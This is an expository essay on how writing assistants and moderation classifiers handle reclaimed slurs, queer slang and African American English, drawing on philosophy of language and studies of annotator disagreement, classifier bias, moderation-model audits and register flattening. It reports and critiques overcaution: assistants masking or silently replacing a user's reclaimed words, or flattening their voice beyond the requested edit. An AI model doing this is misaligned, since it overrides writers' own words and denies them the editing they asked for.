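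Irony explains Al's remark better than it explains a sincere one, since a woman who writes "proud dyke" on a banner may not be mocking anybody. Bianchi accepts that words such as "gay" and "queer" have finished changing meaning and no longer work as echoes. Jusińska therefore combines the two views, arguing that echoes start the process and a new meaning results. That seems right for "queer", but an editor still has to judge how far any other word has changed.

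Anderson and Lepore themselves think slurs offend because they are prohibited, whatever they mean. They recommend a policy they call silentism, which is to avoid using or even mentioning a slur until its power to offend has faded. Bianchi (2024), in *Call me by my name*, describes silentism as the view that the mere sound of a slur gives offence in any context. Some evidence supports this view. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, describes a newer argument by Una Stojnić and Lepore that words that merely sound like slurs also make people uncomfortable, which is hard to explain for theories that locate the offence in a slur's meaning.

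A prohibition with exemptions could explain why one lesbian may call another a dyke without offending her, but not why "dyke" makes a greeting warmer than "woman" would. Sileo (2018), in *The semantics and pragmatics of racial and ethnic slurs*, agrees with much of Anderson and Lepore's case but argues that slurs are more than forbidden words. An assistant that masks every slur is following something close to silentism, even if its developers never considered the theory.

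### Ten experiments on self-labelling

*The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky et al., 2013) reports ten experiments on what leads people to reclaim a derogatory group label by applying it to themselves, and what happens when they do. Participants were more willing to use the label for themselves when their group had power, but their individual power made no difference. After labeling themselves, they felt more powerful, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. The labels also came to seem less negative. These effects appeared only with derogatory labels.

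*How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, an Association for Psychological Science article on the study, explains the study's reasoning. If power is control over something valuable, then people who take over a word used against them gain some power. This gives an editor a reason to distrust synonyms, because changing "dyke" to "lesbian" in a woman's description of herself keeps the fact but may lose the defiance. The experiments bear less directly on the birthday greeting, where the writer applies the word to a friend.

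### Five texts an editor might receive

The four accounts lead to different edits, as a few invented texts show. A woman's profile for a local club reads "Retired teacher, keen gardner, proud dyke." She is clearly using "dyke" to describe herself, and with pride. Jeshion's and Ritchie's accounts both give the word a positive meaning here, and only silentism would have the editor change it. The editor should correct "gardner" and leave "dyke" as it is.

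In the birthday greeting, the word describes someone else, and the signs of affection are in the words around it. Suppose the assistant keeps the word but formalises the rest: "Warmest birthday wishes to the dyke who accompanied me to my first Pride event." If the friendly meaning depends only on who is writing, it survives this edit. But if Bianchi is right that the writer has to make her attitude clear, the edit has removed most of the signs of it, and the editor has to preserve the teasing as well as the word.

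A memoir contains the sentence "He slowed the truck, yelled 'dyke' and threw a can at me." The man uses the word as a slur, with no reclaimed meaning, and the writer needs its full force. Bianchi cites experiments in which people found a speaker less offensive when she reported a slur than when she used one herself, though still somewhat offensive. An assistant that writes "yelled an insult" instead spares the reader the remaining offense but hides why the man threw the can.

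A straight man is writing a novel in which one lesbian picks up another and says "Get in, you old dyke, we're late." "We" and "I" in dialogue refer to the characters, so on Ritchie's account the hidden "we" in a reclaimed slur should too, and the line is friendly within the story. Readers may still not accept it from this author, and scholars dispute whether slurs in fiction keep their power to demean. An editor can tell him that some readers may object, but replacing the word without asking would change how his character talks.

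The last text is a single line with no sign of who wrote it: "Three dykes at the corner table again tonight." It could come from a bartender who is fond of her regulars or from a customer who wants them gone. Every account except silentism depends on information that the line doesn't give.

An assistant could try to guess the writer's identity. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tested a version of this on Italian and Spanish tweets containing LGBTQ+ terms. They had a language model judge from each tweet and its author's profile whether the author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community. They trained a second model on those judgments and combined it with a classifier for reclaimed use. The combined system did no better than an ordinary classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, against 0.90 and 0.67 for the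 ordinary classifier, and neither difference was statistically significant. The ordinary classifier also read the profiles, so the result does not show that profiles are useless.

The labels suggest one reason the guess added so little. The language model classed about 40% of the writers as community insiders, but only 19% of the Italian tweets and 15% of the Spanish ones used the term in a reclaimed way. At least half of the tweets by presumed insiders therefore used the word differently, for example to describe, quote or insult. Even a correct guess about the person in the bar would not settle what the sentence means. An assistant asked to make the line friendlier has to ask who is speaking, although a proofreader can leave "dykes" alone without knowing.

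### How far communities agree

An assistant might avoid judging individual writers by following a general rule, such as keeping a slur wherever the community it targets would accept it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that such a rule could work. They collected about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing hate-speech datasets, and then chose 100 posts each for the f-word, the n-word and the b-word.

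Twenty-one people finished the task. Each judged posts containing one word that a community they belonged to had reclaimed, and six to nine people judged each word. They marked each post as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither, following Jeshion. They also judged whether the use was derogatory, whom it targeted and what the writer was doing with it, such as quoting or being sarcastic. They then said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not.

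The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and researchers usually consider 0.80 high. Overall, alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

| Question about the post | F-word | N-word | B-word |
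|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Whom does it target? | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| What is the writer doing with it? | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| Report it if the author is an insider? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

Alpha can be low even when raters mostly agree. If raters answer "yes" 95% of the time and give their few "no" answers at random, any two of them will agree on about 90% of posts, but alpha will be close to zero because chance alone would produce that much agreement. A similar pattern may explain the alpha of −0.06 for n-word posts by supposed outsiders, since most annotators apparently wanted those posts reported.

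It cannot account for the disagreement about reclamation. Even after the researchers merged pride and insular uses into one category, all the annotators agreed on only 11% to 13% of posts. That is low, even though unanimity is a strict test. Six people who each independently sided with the majority 70% of the time would all agree on about 12% of posts.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One tweet said that "b-words" wanted "a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. In some posts the word was not used as a slur, because the f-word meant a cigarette or the b-word meant a female dog.

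In seven interviews, annotators described differences that more context would not remove. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging mainly to cisgender gay men, which made it out-group language even within the LGBTQ+ community. Another interviewee, who had encountered similar slurs in their native language, said that "any word really" could do harm if the speaker meant it to. Both interviewees who discussed the b-word grew up hearing it mainly as an insult to women and encountered friendly uses later, at college or online.

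Both people interviewed about the n-word thought only Black speakers should use it. One pointed out that the spelling matters, since Black speakers more often reclaim the form ending in "-a", while "-er" more strongly signals malice. A spellchecker that changed "-a" to "-er" would make a friendly greeting look hostile.

Given these results, "what the community accepts" has no clear meaning. An assistant that removes a word whenever one person objects will remove almost every reclaimed use, while one that keeps a word whenever one person approves will remove very little. A majority vote among six people can flip if one person changes their mind, and it would let strangers overrule a writer from their own community. The annotators agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, though even on that question alpha was only 0.33. Whether a text attacks someone is therefore a somewhat firmer basis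 for a rule than whether a word counts as reclaimed.

Chance and colleagues argue that such disagreement is part of how communities negotiate meaning and should not be treated as error. The interviews support this view, but the experiment cannot show whether annotators disagreed because their views differed or because they lacked context. People with identical views could still read a tweet differently without knowing its context, whereas the friend who opens the birthday greeting knows who sent it and why. The researchers also used a small, unusual group of annotators, recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in AI. They do not claim that the annotators represent their communities.

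The annotators tended to be more lenient when they imagined that an insider wrote the post, except with the b-word. Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer. For the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when they imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined an insider. Perspective scores only the text, and its scores for this word fit the assumption that the writer is not Black.

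### Queer slang and reading

Reclaimed slurs are a small part of queer in-group speech. Some older expressions helped people find one another safely. When homosexual acts were illegal in the United States, a man could ask whether someone was "a friend of Dorothy" without saying anything incriminating. Other terms reuse everyday words. "Tea" is gossip, a "bear" is a large, hairy gay man, and a "beard" is a partner who makes someone look straight.

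Much of this vocabulary comes from ballroom, a scene of competitive balls that Black and Latino queer and trans people built in New York. Contestants walk in categories such as "realness", which rewards passing convincingly as, say, a business executive. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann et al., 2025) traces "realness", "shade" and "slay" to Black drag and trans communities and notes a wider debate about outsiders taking up such words and erasing their history. A message from a Black gay man may contain both "slay" and the habitual "be" of AAE, and an assistant that recognises the slang can still "correct" the grammar.

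Ballroom also made an art of ritual insult. To "read" someone is to pick out a real flaw and exaggerate it wittily, usually in front of friends who judge the line and expect an answer. "Shade" is subtler, and an insult can count as shade without stating the flaw at all. A man might write this for a friend's birthday roast:

> Marcus, that wig spent longer in the closet than you did, and it shows.

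Marcus can tell from the exaggeration that this is a game. An assistant that softens the line to "Marcus, your wig looks a little worn" removes the joke and leaves the criticism, which makes the line ruder. As with a reclaimed slur, much of the meaning depends on the relationship. The same sentence from a stranger under Marcus's photo could be harassment. The line contains no slur, so a list of forbidden words would not help an assistant tell the joke from the harassment.

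### What models know of queer slang

Veloso and colleagues built a dataset of 3,405 harmless sentences that use more than 500 queer slang terms, taken from Reddit, podcasts and film and television subtitles. One of the researchers labelled most of the sentences, and 33 volunteers checked a sample. They agreed fairly well with the researcher about what a term meant and whether a sentence was harmful, but much less about whether the author belonged to the group. This is more evidence that a single sentence seldom reveals who wrote it.

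The researchers used the sentences to test small language models trained on 25 different mixes of text. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the text. The models did worse on drag and non-binary slang than on other queer slang, and worse on terms from Black and Latino communities than on terms with no particular ethnic origin. The measure covers whole sentences, so unusual grammar or spelling around a term could explain part of the gap. All the models had at most one billion parameters, far fewer than a leading assistant has.

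The paper also reports that models with less bias against queer people tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. If so, a developer could remove hostile stereotypes from a model and leave it unable to understand how queer people talk. But the correlation was only −0.34, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.67 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship.

One toxicity classifier flagged 8% of these harmless sentences, and another flagged 31%. Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some with "throw shade" or "drag family" scored as high. An assistant that relied on such a classifier could object to the roast of Marcus if the writer called it "shade".

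Queer slang may also affect the mood of a model's replies. Joshua Tint's *Guardrails, not guidance* (2025) compared prompts containing queer slang with similar prompts in heteronormative language. According to Denitto and Savoldi's summary in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), the prompts with slang drew more negative emotional responses. Tint studied replies, not edits, so the finding is only a reason to check whether an edit has made a cheerful message more sombre.

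To test understanding directly, Denitto and Savoldi took 1,024 sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang, and asked four models to define a queer term from each. The prompt included either the term alone or the whole sentence. In half the conditions, it also identified the term as queer slang.

The models' automatic scores were nearly the same, so the researchers checked 200 definitions by hand. Given only the term, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined it correctly 70% of the time and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 64%. Many of the wrong definitions gave a term's everyday meaning, such as the animal for "bear". Given the sentence the term appeared in and told to expect queer slang, Claude got every definition right, while Llama got 90% right and the rest partly right. Both models could define "lesbotorium" only when they had the sentence.

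An assistant that edits a message sees the whole sentence, but nobody tells it to expect queer slang. Denitto and Savoldi scored this combination automatically but did not check the results by hand. The scores were about as good as those with a hint to expect queer slang, which suggests that the sentence may be enough without the hint, but they are too imprecise to settle the question. The sentences were also easier than some that users will paste in, because the researchers discarded vulgar, hostile and ambiguous examples.

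Even definitions that captured a term's core meaning sometimes failed to mention that it came from Black or Latino queer communities, that its users had reclaimed it, or that it could hurt when an outsider said it. These are the facts an editor most needs. A model that lacks them can correctly define "dyke" as "lesbian" and then treat the two words as interchangeable.

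## Why moderation classifiers flag in-group speech

A moderation classifier is a model that labels or scores text as hateful, toxic or against a policy. In the birthday greeting example, it receives the words "the dyke who took me to my first Pride" but usually no information about the two friends, so it can easily flag the harmless greeting as harmful. This kind of error is called a false positive. Classifiers make many of these errors on in-group speech because of how developers build them.

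### How a harmless post gets a high score

Developers typically collect thousands of posts, pay people to label each one as abusive or not, and train a model to predict the labels. The labellers usually see only the text. If they mistake ordinary African American English for abuse, the model learns to make the same mistake.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) measured how much this missing information matters. They asked crowdworkers, three-quarters of whom were white, whether tweets could offend anyone. Workers who saw only the text judged that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% among workers told to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so better understanding may not explain the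 whole drop.

The way researchers choose posts also introduces bias. Abuse is rare in a random sample of tweets, so they often search for posts that contain known slurs. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes a dataset built by searching for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced dictionary of hate speech. Some terms common in AAE appeared on Twitter far more often than others on the list, so the dataset contained too much AAE, and annotators had labelled much of it offensive. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) reports that in another large collection, one of the two topics most typical of abusive tweets was also strongly associated with AAE.

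A classifier trained on such data can learn to rely on a single word. Suppose 1,000 training posts contain "dyke" and annotators labelled 900 of them abusive. The word alone then predicts the label correctly for 90% of those posts. Words like "birthday" and "friend" could lower the score, but only if the training posts include enough friendly uses of "dyke". The same can happen with neutral words. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Google's Perspective API gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements like "I am a gay man", because its training data contained so many insulting uses of "gay".

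Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a violation. If the greeting scores 0.62, a product with a threshold of 0.5 will flag it, but one with a threshold of 0.7 won't. The best threshold can also differ between languages. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to score how likely a tweet was to use an LGBTQ+ term in a reclaimed way. The best threshold was 0.58 for English, 0.50 for Spanish and 0.42 for Italian, so a tweet scoring 0.5 would count as reclaimed in Italian but not in English.

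### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier can catch nearly all the hateful posts in a community and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. For example, a lesbian forum might have 1,000 posts that contain "dyke", 950 of them friendly and 50 hateful. A classifier that flags 90% of the hateful posts and 30% of the friendly ones would flag 45 hateful posts and 285 friendly ones.

| | Hateful | Friendly | Total |
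|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 285 | 330 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 665 | 670 |
| All posts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 330 flagged posts are hateful, or 14%. This share is called precision. It depends on the share of posts that are hateful (*h*), the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, called recall (*r*), and the share of friendly posts that it flags, called the false positive rate (*f*):

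precision = *r* · *h* ÷ [ *r* · *h* + *f* · (1 − *h*) ]

On a site where half the posts containing the word are hateful, 75% of the posts the same classifier flagged would be hateful. A company that tested it there could report good results and still annoy nearly everyone on the forum.

Raising the threshold helps only partly. Suppose the classifier now flags 10% of friendly posts (95) and 60% of hateful ones (30). Precision rises to 24%, but the classifier misses 20 hateful posts instead of five.

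Reclaimed use is less common on the open internet than in the imaginary forum. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relatively rare online, and it made up 9% to 19% of the posts in the paper's dataset, which covers three languages. The other posts were not all hateful, since many contained ordinary words such as "trans" or "gay". Neither that dataset nor the forum shows what people paste into writing assistants. But a friendly writer's chance of being flagged is the false positive rate, 30% at the first threshold, however much hate other people post.

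### What researchers found from 2019 to 2024

Sap and colleagues tested Perspective on pairs of phrases with roughly the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" received a toxicity score of 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, received 95%.

They also trained a classifier on each of two widely used collections of labelled tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Tweets counted as white-aligned if a statistical model associated their vocabulary with white areas. The second classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, it passed 30.5% of the white-aligned ones as normal, but only 4.2% of the AAE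 ones.

The true gap may be wider, because Sap and colleagues counted errors against the crowdworkers' labels. If a worker had wrongly labelled an AAE tweet offensive, a classifier that also labelled it offensive was counted as correct.

Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, then tested the classifiers on tweets by people whose language the same statistical model linked to Black or white areas. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers put a significantly larger share of Black-aligned than white-aligned tweets in a negative category. The classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets offensive and 4.9% hateful, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets.

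Part of that gap comes from vocabulary. The form of the n-word ending in "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. When the researchers compared only tweets containing that form, the Hatebase classifier labelled more than 99% of both groups' tweets either hateful or offensive, so the word almost determined the result by itself. These classifiers used only words and short phrases, which gave them little other information, but Sap and colleagues saw similar bias with a neural network that processed whole tweets. Davidson and colleagues had no human labels for the tweets they tested, so they could show unequal treatment but could not count how many flags were wrong.

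Moderation classifiers can flag queer speech even when it contains no dialect or slur. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examined how toxicity scoring handles "mock impoliteness", the playful rudeness that LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility, as in the roast of Marcus's wig. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result, which was that the algorithm that moderated comments at the New York Times ranked tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, a drag competition, as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. This shows that a scorer that reacts to rude words is a poor detector of hatred, but it doesn't give an error rate, because some of the white nationalists' tweets may have been polite and some of the drag queens' tweets cruel.

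Dorn and colleagues then tested whether telling a model who wrote a text would help. They took tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, removed the slur from each, and kept 109 templates. They filled the gaps with eight words, including "queer", "dyke" and a short form of the f-word. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each sentence would be harmful if written by a member of the group the word names, and if written by an outsider. They called 15.5% of sentences harmful from a member and 82.4% from an outsider.

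When given no information about the author, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 found nearly all the sentences that were harmful when written by an insider, but its precision was only 18%, compared with about 16% for flagging every sentence. Meta's LLaMA 2 reached 19% and Mistral's model 24%. Telling the models that an insider had written the post helped little. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised precision to 31% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for LLaMA 2, but Mistral's model then missed most of the harmful sentences.

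The models also made poor use of clues in the text that the writer belonged to the group, such as the word "us" in the template "some of us are actually really dumb". On 464 sentences with such clear signs, no model's precision exceeded 19% under any prompt. This is partly because few of the sentences were harmful, only about 15 as the published figures imply. But the same figures also imply that GPT-3.5, without extra information, flagged more than half of the 464.

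The researchers chose tweets that Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, had rated highly toxic, so the results exaggerate how often models would fail on ordinary queer speech. The language models date from 2023. The choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in the models' scores when the models had no information about the author, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments. This finding bears directly on the birthday greeting.

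### An audit of Perspective's replacements

Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are replacing scorers like it with language models that apply a written policy. Chance and Chang tested whether the replacements handle reclaimed slurs better. They compared four systems built for moderation and four general-purpose models, using Perspective as a baseline. They needed each of the 300 posts labeled "reclaimed" or "derogatory", but three of the moderation systems don't produce those labels, so the researchers converted their outputs.

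| Moderation system | General-purpose model | How the researchers got a label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | GPT-4o | Asked for it directly |
| Meta's LlamaGuard 3 | Llama 3.1 | Counted "unsafe" as derogatory |
| Google's ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | Counted a violation probability above 0.5 as derogatory |
| The Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard | WildLlama | Counted "harmful request" as derogatory |

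The researchers compared these labels with the majority vote of annotators from the communities concerned, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was negative and the highest, from Llama, was 0.04. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

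WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones as harmful requests, so on this task it worked as a slur detector. LlamaGuard mostly put both reclaimed and derogatory posts in its hate category, although its policy reserves that category for content that demeans or dehumanises people. Omni-Moderation also made the opposite error, giving hate scores near zero to many derogatory posts containing the b-word. Models built for moderation did not consistently do better, since ShieldGemma outperformed Gemma 2 but WildGuard did worse than WildLlama.

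Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. For ShieldGemma, they instead added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. LlamaGuard and WildGuard could not take such instructions. The additions improved detection of reclaimed use for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but made it worse for Llama and WildLlama.

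ShieldGemma's F1 score for reclaimed posts, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But a better score doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. The added sentence also lowered the violation probability of derogatory posts, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. ShieldGemma had become more lenient toward both kinds of post, which raised its score because most of the posts were reclaimed.

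Giving models the definitions changed their written explanations more than their decisions. Without the definitions, models cited details in the posts, such as emojis, hashtags or a playful tone. With them, models repeated the wording of the definitions whichever label they chose.

Several features of the audit probably make the systems look worse than they are. The annotators assumed the author was an insider when judging whether a use was reclaimed, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to do the same. The longer prompt did, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction rather than from the definitions. The researchers also counted every post that annotators marked "neither" kind of reclamation as derogatory, although some of those posts may have been neutral. Finally, the annotators barely agreed about the n-word, which limits how well any system could match their majority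 vote.

Converting outputs matters most for WildGuard, which its developers built to screen chatbot requests, not social media posts. Omni-Moderation's labels are also hard to interpret because the paper describes it as returning probability scores but also reports labels and written explanations from it. All the language models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026. They are more relevant to products that still use these older systems as filters.

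### MultiPRIDE and the value of author profiles

MultiPRIDE, a competition in early 2026, tested newer attempts. Ferrando and colleagues collected 4,983 social media posts with LGBTQ+ terms, and five people labelled each one as reclaimed or not. Nineteen teams then built systems to predict the labels. For Italian and Spanish posts, they could also use the posters' profile descriptions.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
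|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best score, text only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Best score, text and profile | 0.90 | 0.74 | No profiles |

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all others:

macro F1 = (F1 for reclaimed + F1 for not reclaimed) ÷ 2

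The average can hide poor results on reclaimed posts, the rarer class. A system that labelled every post "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48 in English, more than either entry from HB and colleagues. The system in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) scored 0.62 in English, not far behind the winner, but it found only 32% of the reclaimed posts, and only 30% of the posts it labelled reclaimed were correct.

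Italian was easier partly because the word itself often showed whether the use was reclaimed. Three altered spellings of an Italian slur for gay men appeared 61 times in the test posts, always reclaimed, while "trans" was reclaimed in only 5 of 456 cases. A system could score well by memorising such words, but that would not help with a word like "dyke", which people use in both reclaimed and non-reclaimed ways.

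The organisers had also favoured posts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow", so systems could learn to rely on those words too. HB and colleagues found that their system missed casual, affectionate uses in Italian that lacked obvious signs of pride. In English it made the opposite mistake and labelled sarcasm, such as "I'm gay and you're a [f-word]", as reclamation. A similar system might miss "See you Friday, you old dyke" but recognise the birthday greeting as reclamation because it mentions Pride.

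Author profiles helped little. The same entry was scored with and without profiles in 24 cases, including the organisers' baseline systems, and adding profiles lowered the score in 15 of them. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. Two teams blamed irrelevant profile text, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", for diluting the useful clues. Guessing the author's community did not help Tedeschini and Fasulo either. A profile is weak evidence of who is speaking to whom, so these results do not show that an assistant would gain nothing from a user who says, "This is for my best friend, and we're both lesbians."

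The winning English entry gave Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku a list of possible reclaimed terms found in each post. It was the only entry built on a large language model to win any of the five rankings. Smaller models trained on the labelled posts won most of the others.

### From a classifier to an edited message

All these studies tested classification, whereas a writing assistant rewrites text. A classifier's mistakes can still affect an edit if developers use the classifier to check conversations, choose training data, or train the model to avoid toxic text.

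Checks on the conversation are the best documented. Examples include Microsoft's content filter and WildGuard, which the Allen Institute built to judge both requests to a chatbot and its replies. How often such checks block a friendly "dyke" in current assistants can only be inferred. Chance and Chang gave WildGuard posts on their own, and it might classify a post differently when it follows "fix the spelling in this". A check that only blocks text also does not explain why an assistant would replace "dyke" with "amazing woman" when polishing a greeting.

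Training-data filters remove text before the model learns from it. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a huge collection of web pages that Google used to train its T5 models. Its creators had discarded every page containing a banned word, which removed 42% of the pages in AAE but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The filter also removed many pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including some with no sexual or offensive content. A word list is cruder than a classifier, but it has the same flaw of flagging text because of one word.

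A model trained on text filtered this way has fewer examples of African American English and of slurs used in a friendly way. It might then rewrite the dialect into standard English, or fall back on stereotypes when asked to write in it. The filtering of C4 is documented, but applying the finding to today's leading assistants is an inference, because their developers rarely publish their filters in enough detail to check. Even for T5, which was trained on C4, the counts cover only what the filter removed, not how the loss changed the model's edits.

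Detoxification, the remaining route, adjusts a trained model, or the way it chooses words, so that it produces less toxic text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One trained the model further on text that a classifier had rated non-toxic. Others used a second model to make toxic words less likely during writing. The methods harmed GPT-2's handling of AAE and of text that mentioned minority groups more than its handling of white-aligned English. The paper attributes this to the same links between harmless words and toxicity labels that mislead classifiers.

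Detoxification could explain a silent substitution better than a filter could. If training has made "dyke" very unlikely in any sentence, the model may write "woman" without refusing or commenting. But the experiment used GPT-2, which continues text and cannot follow editing requests, while developers of current assistants rely heavily on preference training to discourage toxic replies. The experiment shows that this kind of damage is possible, but it doesn't establish that any current assistant has it.

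To find out which route is responsible, a developer could compare the probabilities of "dyke" and "woman" in the birthday greeting before and after each stage of training, then ask the finished assistant to proofread the greeting with its filter on and off. If "dyke" becomes unlikely only after safety training, removing the filter will not restore it.

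## Register flattening: what rewriting removes

Register flattening is the tendency of rewriting to move different texts toward one polished, formal style. It can change how a writer sounds without changing any word that a classifier would flag. For example, an assistant asked to improve the text to the cousin might write "She will be at church throughout the day," which states the same fact but sounds formal and impersonal.

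### Direction and spread

Flattening has two measurable parts. Rewriting shifts texts in a shared direction, for example toward fewer contractions, and it leaves less variation between them. Either can happen without the other. Suppose three people's messages contain one, three and five contractions per 100 words:

| What the rewriter does | Contractions afterwards | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
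|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Removes one from each message | 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Moves each message toward three | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Halves the number in each message | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Only the last rewriter flattens in both senses.

Researchers often express the size of a shift as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = average change ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical text lies from the average, so a *d* of 1 means rewriting moved texts about that far. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Researchers measure the loss of variation by comparing the variance (the standard deviation squared) before and after rewriting.

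*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that texts people had written before ChatGPT existed became more alike in complexity when GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished them. The variance of a combined measure of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the kind of text. The meaning changed little, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

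Flattening differs from correcting errors and from losing meaning, though one edit can do all three. Fixing "befor" corrects an error, and dropping "been" from "been told you" loses meaning. Changing "She's at church all day" to "She will be at church throughout the day" only flattens. Automatic similarity scores are a weak check for lost meaning because they compare whole texts and may barely change when "been" is dropped.

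### Three hundred personal stories

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports the most detailed test on recent models. It used 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from sources including Reddit posts, oral history transcripts and written recollections. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story once with each of three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second simply asked for a rewrite, and the third asked for an improvement that preserved "the author's voice and emotional tone".

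Van Nuenen then measured 13 markers of style. These are the average changes across the three models when the prompt asked for a general improvement:

| Marker | Change | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text taken up by the 50 most frequent words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Vocabulary richness, based on words used only once | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| Vocabulary diversity, based on how soon words repeat | +52.7% | +1.59 |
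| Average word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Share of function words, such as "the", "of" and "she" | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Concentration of vocabulary in repeated words | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |
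| Average sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |

Each marker moved in the same direction for all three models. Ignoring sign, the average *d* was 1.11. It was 1.16 when the prompt only said "rewrite", so the word "improve" does not explain the shift. The size of the shift varied by model, from 0.60 for GPT-5.4 to 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

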